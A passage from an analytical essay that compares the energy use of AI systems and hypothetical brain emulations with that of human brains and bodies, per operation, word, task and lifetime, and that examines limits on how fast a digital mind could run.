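AI systems also lose some efficiency to the electrical supply. The processors in a large system tend to start and stop heavy calculation in unison, which causes microsecond spikes in demand. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) explains that chips must be throttled to leave a safety margin for these spikes, so a rated wattage is a poor guide to the energy needed to finish a job. The same survey lists Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, at 120 kilowatts. That is about 1,670 watts per accelerator, including the other equipment in the rack.

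At a sustained 10^12 operations per joule, a computer needs 1,000 watts for the central case of 10^15 FLOP/s, fifty times what a brain uses. If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the computer needs only 10 watts and is already twice as efficient as the brain. If it takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the computer needs 100 kilowatts. Using the R200's rated peak instead of sustained efficiency would lower the central figure to 40 watts and make chips look nearly as efficient as the brain.

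The central case yields 0.001 lived seconds per joule, excluding upkeep. That is a tenth of what a person gets from 100 watts of food and 1/1,200 of what Shulman and Bostrom's example requires.

Even 1,000 watts may be too low for a mind that works the way a language model does. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports the metered electricity use of dozens of downloadable models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B took about 3 joules per token on eight H100 chips. For each token, it uses 22 billion of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. By the usual rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter used, which here gives 4.4 × 10^10 operations per token, or 1.5 × 10^10 per joule. That is nearly 70 times lower than the sustained figure, though the estimate is rough because it omits the operations needed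 to read the prompt and look back over earlier text. Efficiency is low mainly because the chips must fetch the model from memory again for every token, and they can share each fetch only by serving many users together.

Litowitz and colleagues assume 1.8 joules and about 10^12 operations per token, which implies a much better rate of 5.6 × 10^11 operations per joule, but they do not tie the two figures to any one model. A sustained 10^12 operations per joule is therefore reasonable for work that keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, such as training. Generating text keeps them less busy, and a mind that has to consult its whole memory at every step might be more like that.

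### Counting synapses instead of FLOP

Olin-Ammentorp, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, compares a spike arriving at a synapse with one multiplication in a neural network, which avoids having to choose a brain-equivalent. He multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by an average of 0.7 spikes per second and divides by the brain's 20 watts. This gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, which chip engineers write as trillions of operations per second per watt.

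He compared this with 170 AI accelerators from the Lincoln AI Computing Survey, a long-running catalogue. Most were below even the lower figure, but some of those using 4-bit and 8-bit numbers approached or passed it.

The comparison favours the chips. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025), a later edition of the catalogue, lists peak performance and peak power gathered from published materials such as trade journals and company benchmarks. The brain's figure is a sustained one that covers all the brain's energy use, including idle neurons and repairs. Chip makers also usually count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. An arriving spike does roughly the work of both, so counting it the same way would double the brain's score.

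A larger doubt is how much computation a synapse does. Olin-Ammentorp concedes that equating a synapse's variable, chemically driven response with multiplying two numbers is reductive. If reproducing each arriving spike took 100 operations, the upper end of Carlsmith's range, the brain would perform 350 to 3,500 trillion operations per joule, far more than any chip in Sharma's collection. Counting synaptic events therefore avoids one uncertain conversion but requires an estimate of how many operations each event represents, which is just as hard to settle.

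### Words

People and language models both produce words, so their energy use per word can be compared without converting neural activity into arithmetic operations. Olin-Ammentorp uses 200 words per minute as a typical conversational speed. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules per minute, or 6 joules per word at that speed. The figure rises to 12 joules at 100 words per minute and falls to 4 at 300.

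He took the machines' energy figures from ML.ENERGY, a public benchmark of language models' electricity use. He included 12 models running on H100 chips or a newer Nvidia generation (B100 in his text, B200 in a figure) and assumed two tokens per word. The models used less energy per word than people, and the difference was statistically significant. He warns that the result depends on operators grouping many requests together.

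Larger models are less efficient. Litowitz and colleagues give a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token depending on model size, which is 0.7 to 14 joules per word at two tokens per word. Their mid-range estimate is 3.6 joules, a little less than a person uses when talking. Yang and Armour measured 3 joules per token for Qwen3-235B, or 6 joules per word, counting only the chips. Google has found that serving a request takes about 1.7 times the energy used by the active chips, which would put Qwen3-235B at around 10 joules per word.

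One objection is that the talker's brain is also seeing, maintaining balance and regulating the body, whereas the chip only produces text. Olin-Ammentorp replies that a brain can't switch these jobs off, so the energy they use should be counted. That is reasonable for estimating how much energy a person's brain needs to produce words. But the estimate doesn't show how efficiently neural tissue handles language, because nobody knows what share of the brain's 20 watts is used for language.

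A spoken word is also a poor measure of thought, as Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges. Someone chatting at 200 words per minute is mostly saying things that take little thought. A novelist who finishes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day uses 576 joules of brain energy per word, nearly a hundred times the conversational figure. Energy per word also varies for machines. A "reasoning" model writes a long hidden draft before it answers, and if it produces ten hidden tokens for each visible one, the energy per visible word rises at least elevenfold. Energy per word is a fair way to compare brains and machines only when the words take similar effort and are of similar quality.

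### Answers and errands

Comparing energy per finished task at least holds the output constant. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) compiled 134 published estimates, from 13 sources, of the energy that AI systems use to complete a task. Some sources counted only the AI chips, some the whole server, and some the cooling as well, so Bahi adjusted the estimates to a common boundary of server plus facility overhead. Bahi then took the median of selected estimates for each kind of task.

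A brain's power use stays close to 20 watts whatever it is doing, so dividing these energy figures by 20 watts gives the time a brain could run on the same energy.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Brain time at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a short text | 0.0023 | 0.0011–0.0034 | 0.4 seconds |
| Classify an image | 0.0079 | 0.0068–0.0090 | 1.4 seconds |
| Summarise a text | 0.055 | 0.044–0.067 | 10 seconds |
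| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 minute |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 minutes |
| One task delegated to an agent | 150 | 60–290 | 7.5 hours |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 4.5 days |

A machine uses less energy than a brain if a person would take longer than the time in the last column to do the job equally well. Summarising a text takes anyone more than ten seconds, so small models built for summarising use much less energy than a brain. Most people recognise what is in a picture in a fraction of a second, so the brain still uses less energy for that task.

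A short chat answer contains 250 to 500 visible tokens, or about 125 to 250 words. Few people could type that much in a minute, let alone compose it, so the machine is ahead if its answer is as good. The answer takes 5 to 10 joules per word, including the energy for processing the question and cooling the building. This is close to the 6 joules per word that a person uses when speaking.

Of the figures for modern assistants, the one for chat is the best supported. Five estimates for the standard versions of ChatGPT, Gemini or similar services fall between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. The lowest comes from Google's measurements across its own data centres. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 without explaining how the company arrived at it. A widely repeated figure from 2023 was much higher, at about 3 watt-hours.

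The evidence for reasoning answers is weaker. Nine of the ten estimates behind the 4.7 watt-hour figure come from one modelling study, which inferred energy from response speeds and assumptions about hardware. If its assumptions are wrong, all nine estimates are wrong too.

An agent is a language model that carries out a job in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and testing it. Its energy use is hard to estimate because at each step it goes back over a growing record of its work. The 150 watt-hour figure comes from one analyst, Zeke Hausfather, who used logs of his own use. Most of his range reflects uncertainty about the energy needed to reuse text the model has already processed. No provider discloses this, so he assumed between 1% and 25% of the energy needed to read new text. Two estimates for a whole coding session, 41 and 600 watt-hours, differ partly because people give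 agents very different amounts of work. An agent that uses 150 watt-hours on a task would have to replace a full working day of human thought to use no more energy than a brain, and nobody has recorded how long people would have taken to do the tasks in these logs.

### Correct answers in mathematics

Such figures don't show whether the answers were right. Yang and Armour addressed this by running 86 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on seven benchmarks covering science, mathematics, coding and other skills. They used six kinds of hardware, from a gaming graphics card to a server with eight H100s. They kept the machines fully loaded with requests and measured the chips' energy use directly, including the energy used for hidden reasoning.

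Their most useful test here is the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Among the 29 combinations of model, settings and hardware that got at least 80% right, energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours. The lowest figure came from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, running on a single workstation card at medium reasoning effort, and the highest from GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, running on eight H100s.

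Human contestants fall within this range. They have three hours for 15 problems, and a 20-watt brain uses 60 watt-hours in that time. A student who solves 12 problems, also 80%, uses 5 watt-hours per solved problem, and one who solves five uses 12 watt-hours. The most efficient machine uses less than a third as much energy as the strong student, and the least efficient uses ten times as much. Applying Google's ratio of 1.7 to cover the rest of the data centre raises the machines' range to between 2.6 and 85 watt-hours, which still includes the strong student.

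The spread suggests that much of the energy does not improve the answers. On one card, a version of IBM's Granite scored 77.6 across the seven benchmarks and used 1,307 watt-hours, while a version of Google's Gemma scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours. Turning on hidden reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average for a median gain of 4.5 points, and 8 of 44 pairs scored lower with it on. Some of these drops happened because the models hit the length limit before finishing. Storing the parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 cut energy use by about a quarter with no measurable change in score.

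### Professional work

An AIME problem takes a person minutes and has one right answer, but most paid work takes longer and is harder to mark. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) measured the energy that AI agents used on 220 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic assignments from 44 occupations. The tasks include drawing up accounts for a music tour and planning a factory schedule. A professional had already done each task and recorded how long it took.

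A language model judged the agent's work against the professional's without being told which was which, and the agent succeeded if it won or tied. The researchers measured the energy used by processors, AI chips and memory throughout each batch of tasks, so the totals include failed attempts and time spent waiting. They weighted the results by the size of each part of the American economy.

Z.ai's GLM 5.2, the model whose work was worth the most, used 430,000 joules (119 watt-hours) per task, enough to run a human brain for six hours. Google's much smaller Gemma 4 31B used 27 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 81 minutes, and saved about two-thirds as much expert time as GLM 5.2.

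These figures are energy per attempt, and a failed attempt is worth little. The published success rates and weights imply that GLM 5.2 succeeded on about 58% of the work, so it used 206 watt-hours per success. The professionals took an average of 3.2 hours on the tasks where it succeeded, which is 64 watt-hours for a 20-watt brain, so GLM 5.2 used a little over three times as much energy. By the same calculation, Gemma 4 31B used nearly the same energy as the brain, with each attempt using 27 watt-hours and replacing about 22 watt-hours of expert thinking.

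The ratio for GLM 5.2 varies a good deal between kinds of work, as these six groups show.

| Kind of work | Success rate | Machine energy per success (Wh) | Expert hours | Brain energy (Wh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 69% | 199 | 6.1 | 122 | 1.6 |
| Computing and mathematics | 80% | 123 | 3.7 | 73 | 1.7 |
| Management | 79% | 127 | 3.4 | 68 | 1.9 |
| Sales | 55% | 179 | 1.6 | 33 | 5.5 |
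| Law | 60% | 171 | 1.3 | 26 | 6.5 |
| Healthcare | 28% | 438 | 3.0 | 61 | 7.2 |

The machine did relatively well on tasks that take people a long time and badly on tasks it often failed. It used at least as much energy as a brain in all 13 groups that Zeinali and colleagues examined. But each occupation contributed only five tasks, and some groups contain a single occupation, so the ranking of the groups could easily change with a different selection of tasks.

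### What distorts the comparison

Retrying is an energy-intensive way to deal with failure. When Zeinali and colleagues gave GLM 5.2 four attempts at each task and credited it if any one succeeded, energy use rose fourfold but the value of the work rose by only 26%. A user who stopped after the first success would waste less energy, but would have to recognise that the attempt had succeeded.

The study's way of judging success is also weak. Its automated judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. The scoring counts a tie as a full success and a narrow loss as a failure, although a nearly finished report is often useful. The choice of comparison work affects the results even more. When the researchers compared GLM 5.2's work with that of professionals who had AI assistance, it matched theirs about half as often, and the expert time it saved fell from 1.64 hours per task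 to about 0.58.

The figures also leave out the time someone spends checking the machine's work. Half an hour of checking would add 10 watt-hours of brain energy to GLM 5.2's 119, which barely changes the energy comparison, but it would cancel nearly a third of the time saved. The comparison also favours the person, because the 20-watt figure leaves out sleep and the rest of the body. None of the figures include the energy used to train the models or educate the professionals.

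Almost no energy data exist for the most capable systems. Yang and Armour could not meter models that companies offer only over the internet, and Zeinali and colleagues also used only models they could run themselves. According to Bahi, no provider has published energy measurements for a leading closed agent. Such systems may well use more energy per token than open ones, but they may also fail less often, which lowers the energy per success. It is therefore unclear which way the missing figures would shift the comparison.

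These numbers go out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy used by its median text request fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), a study of models small enough to run on local machines, found that accuracy per joule rose 18-fold in 16 months. Better models accounted for a factor of 3.0 and better chips for 5.9. Yang and Armour, who compared models on the same hardware, found no clear trend in energy per benchmark point between models released in 2024 and in 2026. Newer models scored higher, but those set to reason also tended to use more energy. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the energy needed for an old task falls quickly, while people keep turning to models that use more energy on harder tasks.

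### Where machines lead and where they trail

For finished work, measurements no longer support the claim that the brain is orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than AI. Machines use less energy than people on routine text such as summaries and short written answers, and about as much as a person talking. On competition mathematics, they use more or less than people depending on the model. On professional assignments, the best open model tested uses about three times as much energy as a person. Nobody can yet make the comparison for the strongest closed models, or for long errands that have no human time to compare against. Many neuroscientists still describe the brain as far more efficient than AI. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains manage lifelong learning and flexible reasoning on orders of magnitude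 less energy, which may well be true of learning.

At the central estimate, machines perform one-fiftieth as many operations per joule as the brain, with a range from twice as many to 5,000 times fewer. They can still match the brain's energy use per task because they need fewer operations. At a sustained 10^12 operations per joule, the 0.34 watt-hours used for a short chat answer is enough for about 1.2 × 10^15 operations, and text generation probably gets fewer. The brain of a person who takes three minutes to write the same answer performs the equivalent of 1.8 × 10^17 operations at the central estimate, about 150 times as many. The language model also does nearly none of the other things a brain does in those three minutes.

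An AI built from scratch can save energy in this way. A brain emulation, which has to reproduce the brain's own activity, cannot.

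## Upkeep, upbringing and manufacture

A person who gets 100 watts from food uses about 20 for the brain and 80 for the rest of the body, so upkeep takes four times as much energy as thought. Premise 3 of the argument is Shulman and Bostrom's expectation that digital minds will avoid most of this upkeep. Testing it requires deciding how much supporting energy use to count on each side, since a person also needs farms, houses and schools, and a computer needs cooling, spare capacity and chip factories.

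### How much of a person to count

The table sets five ways of counting a person against the 1,000 watts that a machine draws in the central case.

| What counts as the person | Watts | Machine's power as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 | 50 |
| Whole body | 100 | 10 |
| Body and food production | about 600 | 1.7 |
| Average share of the world's energy use | 2,500 | 0.4 |
| Average share in a rich country | 10,000 | 0.1 |

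The third row assumes that farming, processing, transport and cooking take five joules of fuel and electricity for every joule eaten, a rough figure for an industrial food system. At ten joules, the row would come to 1,100 watts and the machine would be slightly more energy-efficient. The fourth row divides humanity's primary energy use (energy before power stations and engines convert it), about 2 × 10^13 watts, by 8.1 billion people.

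At the central estimate, a digital mind uses far more power than a human brain or body, but less than the average person's share of the power used by the world economy. The result depends as much on how much computing is assumed to match a brain as on what is counted as human power use. At the low end of the range for that computing, the digital mind uses less power than a brain, and at the high end it uses more than the human figure in every row of the table.

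The machine's advantage over the world average also depends on how its electricity is generated, because its 1,000 watts are electricity and the person's 2,500 are mostly fuel. A power station that converts 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity must burn 2,500 watts of fuel to supply 1,000, which equals the person's use. With solar or wind power, the machine still uses less.

The world average is a poor measure of upkeep. It includes holiday flights and aluminium smelters, and many people live on far less. It also includes roads, ports and power grids that a digital mind would depend on too, and counting these only for the person biases the comparison. It is better to compare the third row, which covers a body and the system that feeds it, with a machine, its cooling and its share of the factory.

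### Hours lived and hours worked

A person who lives for 80 years and works 1,800 hours a year for 40 of them spends 72,000 of about 700,000 hours working, or about 10%. Food eaten during the other 90% supports childhood, sleep, leisure and old age. If all the food eaten in a lifetime is counted toward the work, each working hour takes about 970 watt-hours, close to the 1,000 watt-hours that the 1,000-watt machine uses in an hour. On the world-average energy budget of 2,500 watts, each working hour takes about 24,000 watt-hours.

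This is a reasonable way to compare workers, but it does not suit an argument about lived time. Childhood, leisure and retirement make up most of a life, so they count as benefits. Sleep is the only large item one might deduct. If a person sleeps for a third of the time, 100 watts of food works out to 150 watts when averaged over waking hours alone, and the body is still much more efficient than the machine. The same deduction might apply to a brain emulation, since a close enough copy of a brain could need sleep for the same reasons the brain does.

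### Cooling, idling and the rest of the computer

The best data on how much power AI machines use in operation come from Google. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports power measurements from across the company's fleet of TPUs, the AI chips it designs. Between 39% and 55% of each machine's power went to the host computer that feeds data to the chips. The paper's emissions figures imply that cooling and power delivery added about 10% more.

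Idle machines also use a lot of energy. According to Schneider and colleagues, underused machines draw about 60% of their average power when idle. At that rate, a machine that was idle half the time would use 43% more energy per hour of work than one that ran continuously. The increase is smaller for a chip on its own. In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) put Nvidia's A100 at 400 watts when training a model and 85 when idle, so the same idle time would add only 21%.

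Google's measurements combine all these losses in one number. Its 2024 chip, the TPU v6e, used 0.86 kilowatt-hours for every 10^18 operations, which is 3.2 × 10^11 operations per joule. Averaged over busy and idle time, the chips ran at about a tenth of their rated speed. At that efficiency, a machine would draw 3,100 watts to supply 10^15 FLOP/s, more than the average person's share of the world's energy use. Newer chips should do better, and a single mind that thought without a break would waste less energy on idling. Google's total energy use was 1.7 times that of the chips alone, and applying this ratio to the 1,000-watt machine gives a lower estimate of 1,700 watts.

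### Making and replacing the chips

In Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology*, Alex de Vries estimated how much electricity factories used to make AI chips in 2023 and 2024. He worked out how many silicon wafers each type of chip needed, including those for its memory, and multiplied their area by published figures for electricity per square centimetre. Dividing his totals by the number of chips gives about 150 kilowatt-hours for an A100, 200 for an H100 and 390 for Nvidia's newer B100 or B200. Memory accounts for about three-fifths of the H100's total. Much of the rest goes into making defective processors, which de Vries calculated would be more than half of those on each wafer.

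These amounts are small compared with what the chips use in operation. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Nvidia's H100 GPUs will consume more power than some countries* that an H100 that is busy 61% of the time uses about 3,740 kilowatt-hours a year. At that rate, it takes about 20 days to use as much electricity as the factories used to make its silicon. Falk and colleagues took an A100 apart to analyse what it was made of, and also found that running the card accounted for at least 98% of its use of fossil resources over a three-year life.

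Making the wafers takes only part of the energy used in manufacture. Nobody publishes the total for an AI machine, but carbon emissions give a rough idea. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), a study of a French supercomputer, attributes 164 kilograms of carbon dioxide to making each H100 and 1,400 kilograms to making the host computer that serves four of them. By these figures, the host computer accounts for more than two-thirds of the manufacturing emissions. When Schneider and colleagues included host computers and the construction of data centres, manufacture added 10–13% to the emissions from six years of running the machines on average grid electricity. A reasonable guess is that manufacture also adds about a tenth to the energy used in running them, though some factory emissions don't come from energy use.

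In *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) estimated that the carbon emissions from making a single Nvidia workstation card rose steadily from 2013 to 2025. They had to model these emissions using chip area and memory size because manufacturers disclose so little. But newer cards also did far more computation. At Google, manufacturing emissions per operation fell by two-thirds between a chip from 2020 and the v6e.

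Adding a tenth for manufacture raises the machine's power use from 1,700 watts to about 1,900. In the formula for lived seconds per joule, u, the upkeep for each unit of thinking, is then about 0.9 for the machine and 4 for a human body. Premise 3 is therefore right about proportions, but the machine's overheads are still 900 watts, enough to feed nine people. The central estimate falls to about 0.0005 lived seconds per joule, compared with 0.01 for a person on food alone and 0.0017 when the energy used to produce the food is included. To match the whole body at today's efficiency, a digital mind would have to run on about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is within the range but near its low end.

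The claim about matter is weaker than the claim about energy. Falk and colleagues found that manufacturing accounted for 85% of an A100's use of minerals and metals and 99% of its cancer-related toxicity. Hardware also wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. Falk and colleagues assumed a life of three years, Google's researchers assumed six, and the French study assumed ten, with some reuse of parts. If each machine lasted six years, a mind that lived for 80 years would go through about 13 machines.

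A body uses ordinary food to replace most of its own parts, and its 100 watts include the energy for these repairs. A chip can't repair itself, and only a few factories can make its replacement. Greenpeace's *Chipping Point* (2025) reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes the processors for AI chips, while SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, mainly in South Korea and Japan. A war or an earthquake there could stop the supply. People can also survive for weeks on body fat, whereas a data centre that loses grid power depends on batteries and generators. The H100 section of the French supercomputer burns about 900 litres of diesel a year for emergency power. Because these arrangements use little energy while they work, comparing energy use doesn't show how fragile they are.

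### Raising a person and training a model

A human body that uses 100 watts for 25 years consumes about 22 megawatt-hours. Olin-Ammentorp equates this with the energy needed to train a language model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards and far less capable than most 25-year-olds. He attributes the difference to how each learns. Training adjusts all of a model's parameters over all of its data, whereas an experience changes only the parts of a brain involved in it.

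Training larger models takes far more energy. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives 433 megawatt-hours for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, which is enough for 20 human upbringings. Unofficial estimates suggest that training GPT-4 took about 57 million chip-hours on A100s. At 400 watts per chip, that is 22,800 megawatt-hours, enough for more than 1,000 upbringings.

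One person's upbringing produces one adult, but a model trained once can run as any number of copies. If 20 copies of BLOOM each did a working lifetime's work, each copy's share of the training energy would equal the energy used in one upbringing. Spread over a working lifetime of 72,000 hours, an upbringing adds about 300 watt-hours to each hour of work. BLOOM's training energy falls to the same level once the model has done work that would take people 1.4 million hours. If each request replaces a page that takes a person 50 minutes to write, that point comes after 1.7 million requests, or about four hours of traffic for a service that receives 10 million a day. By the same calculation, GPT-4 would need about nine days of traffic at that rate.

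The comparison leaves things out on both sides. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) argues that developers should report the energy used by whole research projects, including development, not just the final training run. If the rest of the project used three times as much energy as BLOOM's final run, the break-even point would be four times as far away. A model may also become obsolete within a year or two, while a person uses an education for decades. The human figure of 22 megawatt-hours covers only food. At the world average energy use of 2,500 watts per person, someone uses about 550 megawatt-hours in 25 years. That is more than the electricity used to train BLOOM, but a fuel-burning power station would need roughly 1,100 megawatt-hours of fuel to generate that electricity.

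Training adds a lot of energy per answer for a model that few people use and a negligible amount for a popular service. OpenAI's Sam Altman has defended his industry's energy use by comparing training to raising a person. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said (quoted in Afifi-Sabet 2026, *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*). His comparison holds for energy as long as many users share the model. One objection is that parents don't raise children in order to get answers from them. If lived time is what matters, the 25 years of upbringing count as a benefit. Training would count in the same way only if the model had experiences worth having during it, and nobody has shown that any model does.

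Another objection is that children grow up whether or not anyone trains a model, so AI does not save the energy used to raise them.

### Does a machine save a writer's upkeep?

The same problem arises whenever someone compares a machine's energy use with a worker's whole footprint. The best-known example is *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that AI emits between 130 and 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page than a human writer.

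"The Carbon Emissions of Writing and Illustrating Are Lower for AI than for Humans" assumes that a person writes 300 words an hour, a rate taken from an account of Mark Twain's output, so a 250-word page takes about 50 minutes. It counts the writer's emissions as 50 minutes' worth of an average resident's yearly total, which is 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in the United States and 1.9 in India. That comes to 1,400 grams per page in the United States and 180 in India. For ChatGPT, the paper estimates 2.2 grams per query. Most of this is a share of the emissions from training, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model every month and answered 10 million queries a day. The rest comes from an informal online estimate.

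If one query produces one page, these figures make ChatGPT's emissions about 640 times lower than an American's and 80 times lower than an Indian's. The published ratios, 1,100 and 130, would fit a query that produces about 400 words. This difference is small compared with the effect of choosing what to count.

The 1,400 grams come almost entirely from the writer's heating, travel, food and shopping. A writer who hands a page to ChatGPT still eats and heats the house. In life-cycle assessment, an attributional study divides existing impacts among activities, while a consequential study estimates what would change if someone made a different choice. Tomlinson and colleagues did an attributional study, which is a legitimate way to account for emissions, but readers could easily take the result to mean that switching to AI would cut emissions by a factor of hundreds.

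The article by Tomlinson and colleagues contains most of what a consequential estimate needs. A laptop running for the time it takes to write a page emits 27 grams of CO2e. If the writer switched it off and used ChatGPT instead, emissions would fall by about 25 grams, to a twelfth of the laptop's. If the writer kept using the laptop for something else, the saving would vanish, and if the writer went for a drive, total emissions would rise. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that freed time may bring new environmental impacts, and that cheaper text may lead people to demand much more of it.

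Even under attributional rules, the AI's advantage depends on how little the person does. The article counts a minute spent typing a request as 30 grams of an American's footprint, about 15 times the emissions of the AI itself. Including that minute cuts the American ratio from 640 to about 43. Ten minutes of checking and correcting would add another 285 grams and cut the ratio to a little over four. The article leaves out revision because human drafts need it too, which is fair only if AI and human drafts need about the same amount.

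The counterfactual objection refutes the claim that giving a person's task to a machine saves that person's upkeep. It does not refute Shulman and Bostrom's comparison, which concerns whose lives a scarce supply of energy should support. In that comparison, a human who isn't supported goes without food and shelter, which does save energy, so the calculation should include the full upkeep of both humans and digital minds.

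### Pausing, storing and copying

Pausing digital minds could also save energy. A person who is idle or asleep still needs most of those 100 watts. An operator could stop a digital mind, save its state to disk, and either switch off the hardware or use it to run another mind. The stopped mind would use no energy, though it would also experience nothing.

The savings depend on how much data the mind contains. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the synapses of a human brain hold 59 to 590 terabytes of long-term information, assuming 4.7 bits per synapse. A few dozen large hard drives could store 590 terabytes. Sending that much to another data centre at 100 gigabits per second would take 13 hours, and sending 59 terabytes would take about 80 minutes.

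Keeping a brain emulation ready to run is much harder. The largest AI accelerator in Olin-Ammentorp's survey has 288 gigabytes of memory, so an emulation would need between about 200 and 2,000 of them just to hold its synapses. Even if each drew only the 85 watts of an idle A100, 200 would use 17 kilowatts while idle. An emulation might keep rarely used memories in slower storage, but a spike can arrive at any synapse, and nobody knows how much of a brain could tolerate the delay. A language model can serve many users at once from the same memory, but emulations of different people could not share memory this way because each has its own synapses.

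Copying a trained digital mind saves the energy of upbringing, because each exact copy starts with everything the original knows. Even a brain emulation needs only one biological childhood and one scan, however many copies are made. Shulman and Bostrom contrast this with human reproduction, which takes nine months to produce a baby who still has everything to learn. They also point out that if a new edition does more valuable work on the same hardware, the owners have a reason to delete the old one and replace it. Such a population would use almost no energy on childhood or old age, and many of its members might have very short lives.

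## How fast a digital mind could run, and what speed costs

Premise 4 of the argument is that a digital mind can run faster than a brain. A brain emulation's subjective speed-up is simulated time divided by clock time, so an emulation that simulates an hour of brain activity in 36 seconds has a speed-up of 100. The largest brain simulations so far run slower than real time. An AI built from scratch doesn't simulate a brain, so the only way to estimate its speed-up is to time it and a person on the same task, and the result depends on the task.

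A job can also finish sooner without anyone thinking faster. Suppose a person takes ten hours to translate a report. One digital mind with a speed-up of 10 would finish in an hour, but would live through ten hours of work in that time. Ten digital minds at human speed, each with a tenth of the pages, would also finish in an hour, and each would live through only one hour of work. A single mind at human speed could also finish in an hour, and live through only that hour, if it used a method with a tenth as many steps. Adding minds raises throughput, the amount of work finished per hour, but it doesn't speed up a job in which every step depends on the one before, such as following a long proof.

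### Why component speed is not thinking speed

The usual argument that digital minds could be fast, which Shulman and Bostrom also make, is that processor clocks tick faster than neurons fire and electronic signals travel faster than nerve signals. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light. Hanson calculates in *Scales*, from signal speeds alone, that a brain-sized emulation could run one million to 300 million times faster than the brain.

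Clock rates alone overstate the speed-up because simulating each neural event takes many machine cycles, which Hanson's millionfold estimate allows for. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react to its inputs, while the fastest circuits he cites switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, over 10 billion times faster. If a program takes 10,000 times as long as one switch to compute whether a neuron fires, it finishes in 15 billionths of a second, and the emulation runs about 1.3 million times faster than a brain.

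On an ordinary 3-gigahertz processor, one tick takes about 220 times as long as Hanson's fastest circuit takes to switch, so 10,000 ticks take 3.3 microseconds and the speed-up falls to 6,000. Hanson also allots his 10,000 cycles to the neuron's whole 20-millisecond reaction. A simulation that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds needs 200 steps to cover that time, and if each step took 10,000 ticks, the speed-up would be only 30. A well-designed chip might need far fewer ticks per step. Still, reasonable assumptions about the program and the circuits can lower the estimate from a million to a few dozen.

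Moving data takes time too. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese language model, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. Nvidia's B200 chip reads 8 terabytes per second from memory, so at one byte per parameter it needs 6 milliseconds, or millions of clock cycles, to fetch those 49 billion parameters. A single B200 could therefore write at most about 160 tokens a second for one user, even if the arithmetic took no time and the whole model fitted in its memory.

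### Steps that more processors cannot shorten

Dividing the model among many chips reduces fetching time, because each chip fetches only its own part. But the chips then have to exchange results before any can continue. An emulation has the same problem, since a brain's state at each moment depends on its state just before.

Suppose an emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and its processors need 1 microsecond to synchronise after each step. One simulated second contains 10,000 steps, so synchronising takes at least 10 milliseconds of clock time. The emulation can't exceed 100 times human speed, however many processors it has and however fast they calculate. In general:

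maximum speed-up = simulated time per step ÷ shortest clock time per step

A machine simulating a brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds would have to finish each step in a tenth of a billionth of a second to run a million times faster than the brain. That is less than one clock cycle of an ordinary processor, and a signal at half the speed of light travels 1.5 centimetres in that time.

Programmers could raise the maximum speed by synchronising processors less often. Signals between distant parts of a brain take several milliseconds to arrive, so the processors simulating those parts needn't exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds. Exchanging them once per simulated millisecond would raise the maximum from 100 to 1,000 times the speed of a brain. Neighbouring neurons influence each other sooner, so the program would have to keep them on the same processor where possible.

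The size of the machine also limits its speed. Hanson's signal ratios are for an emulation no bigger than a brain. He notes that a smaller one could run proportionally faster, and by the same reasoning a bigger one has to run slower. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain and 10^12 operations per joule, a speed-up of 10,000 takes 10 megawatts. That is about 83 racks at 120 kilowatts each, which would fill a room roughly 16 metres across if each rack took up 3 square metres. A signal at half the speed of light crosses the room in about 0.1 microseconds. The fastest nerve fibres take 1,250 microseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain, about 12,000 times as long. Beyond a speed-up of about 10,000, then, the emulation's fastest signals would start to arrive late. If the emulation needed 10^18 FLOP/s, the larger machine would reach this limit at a speed-up of about 1,000. Denser and more efficient hardware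 would raise both limits.

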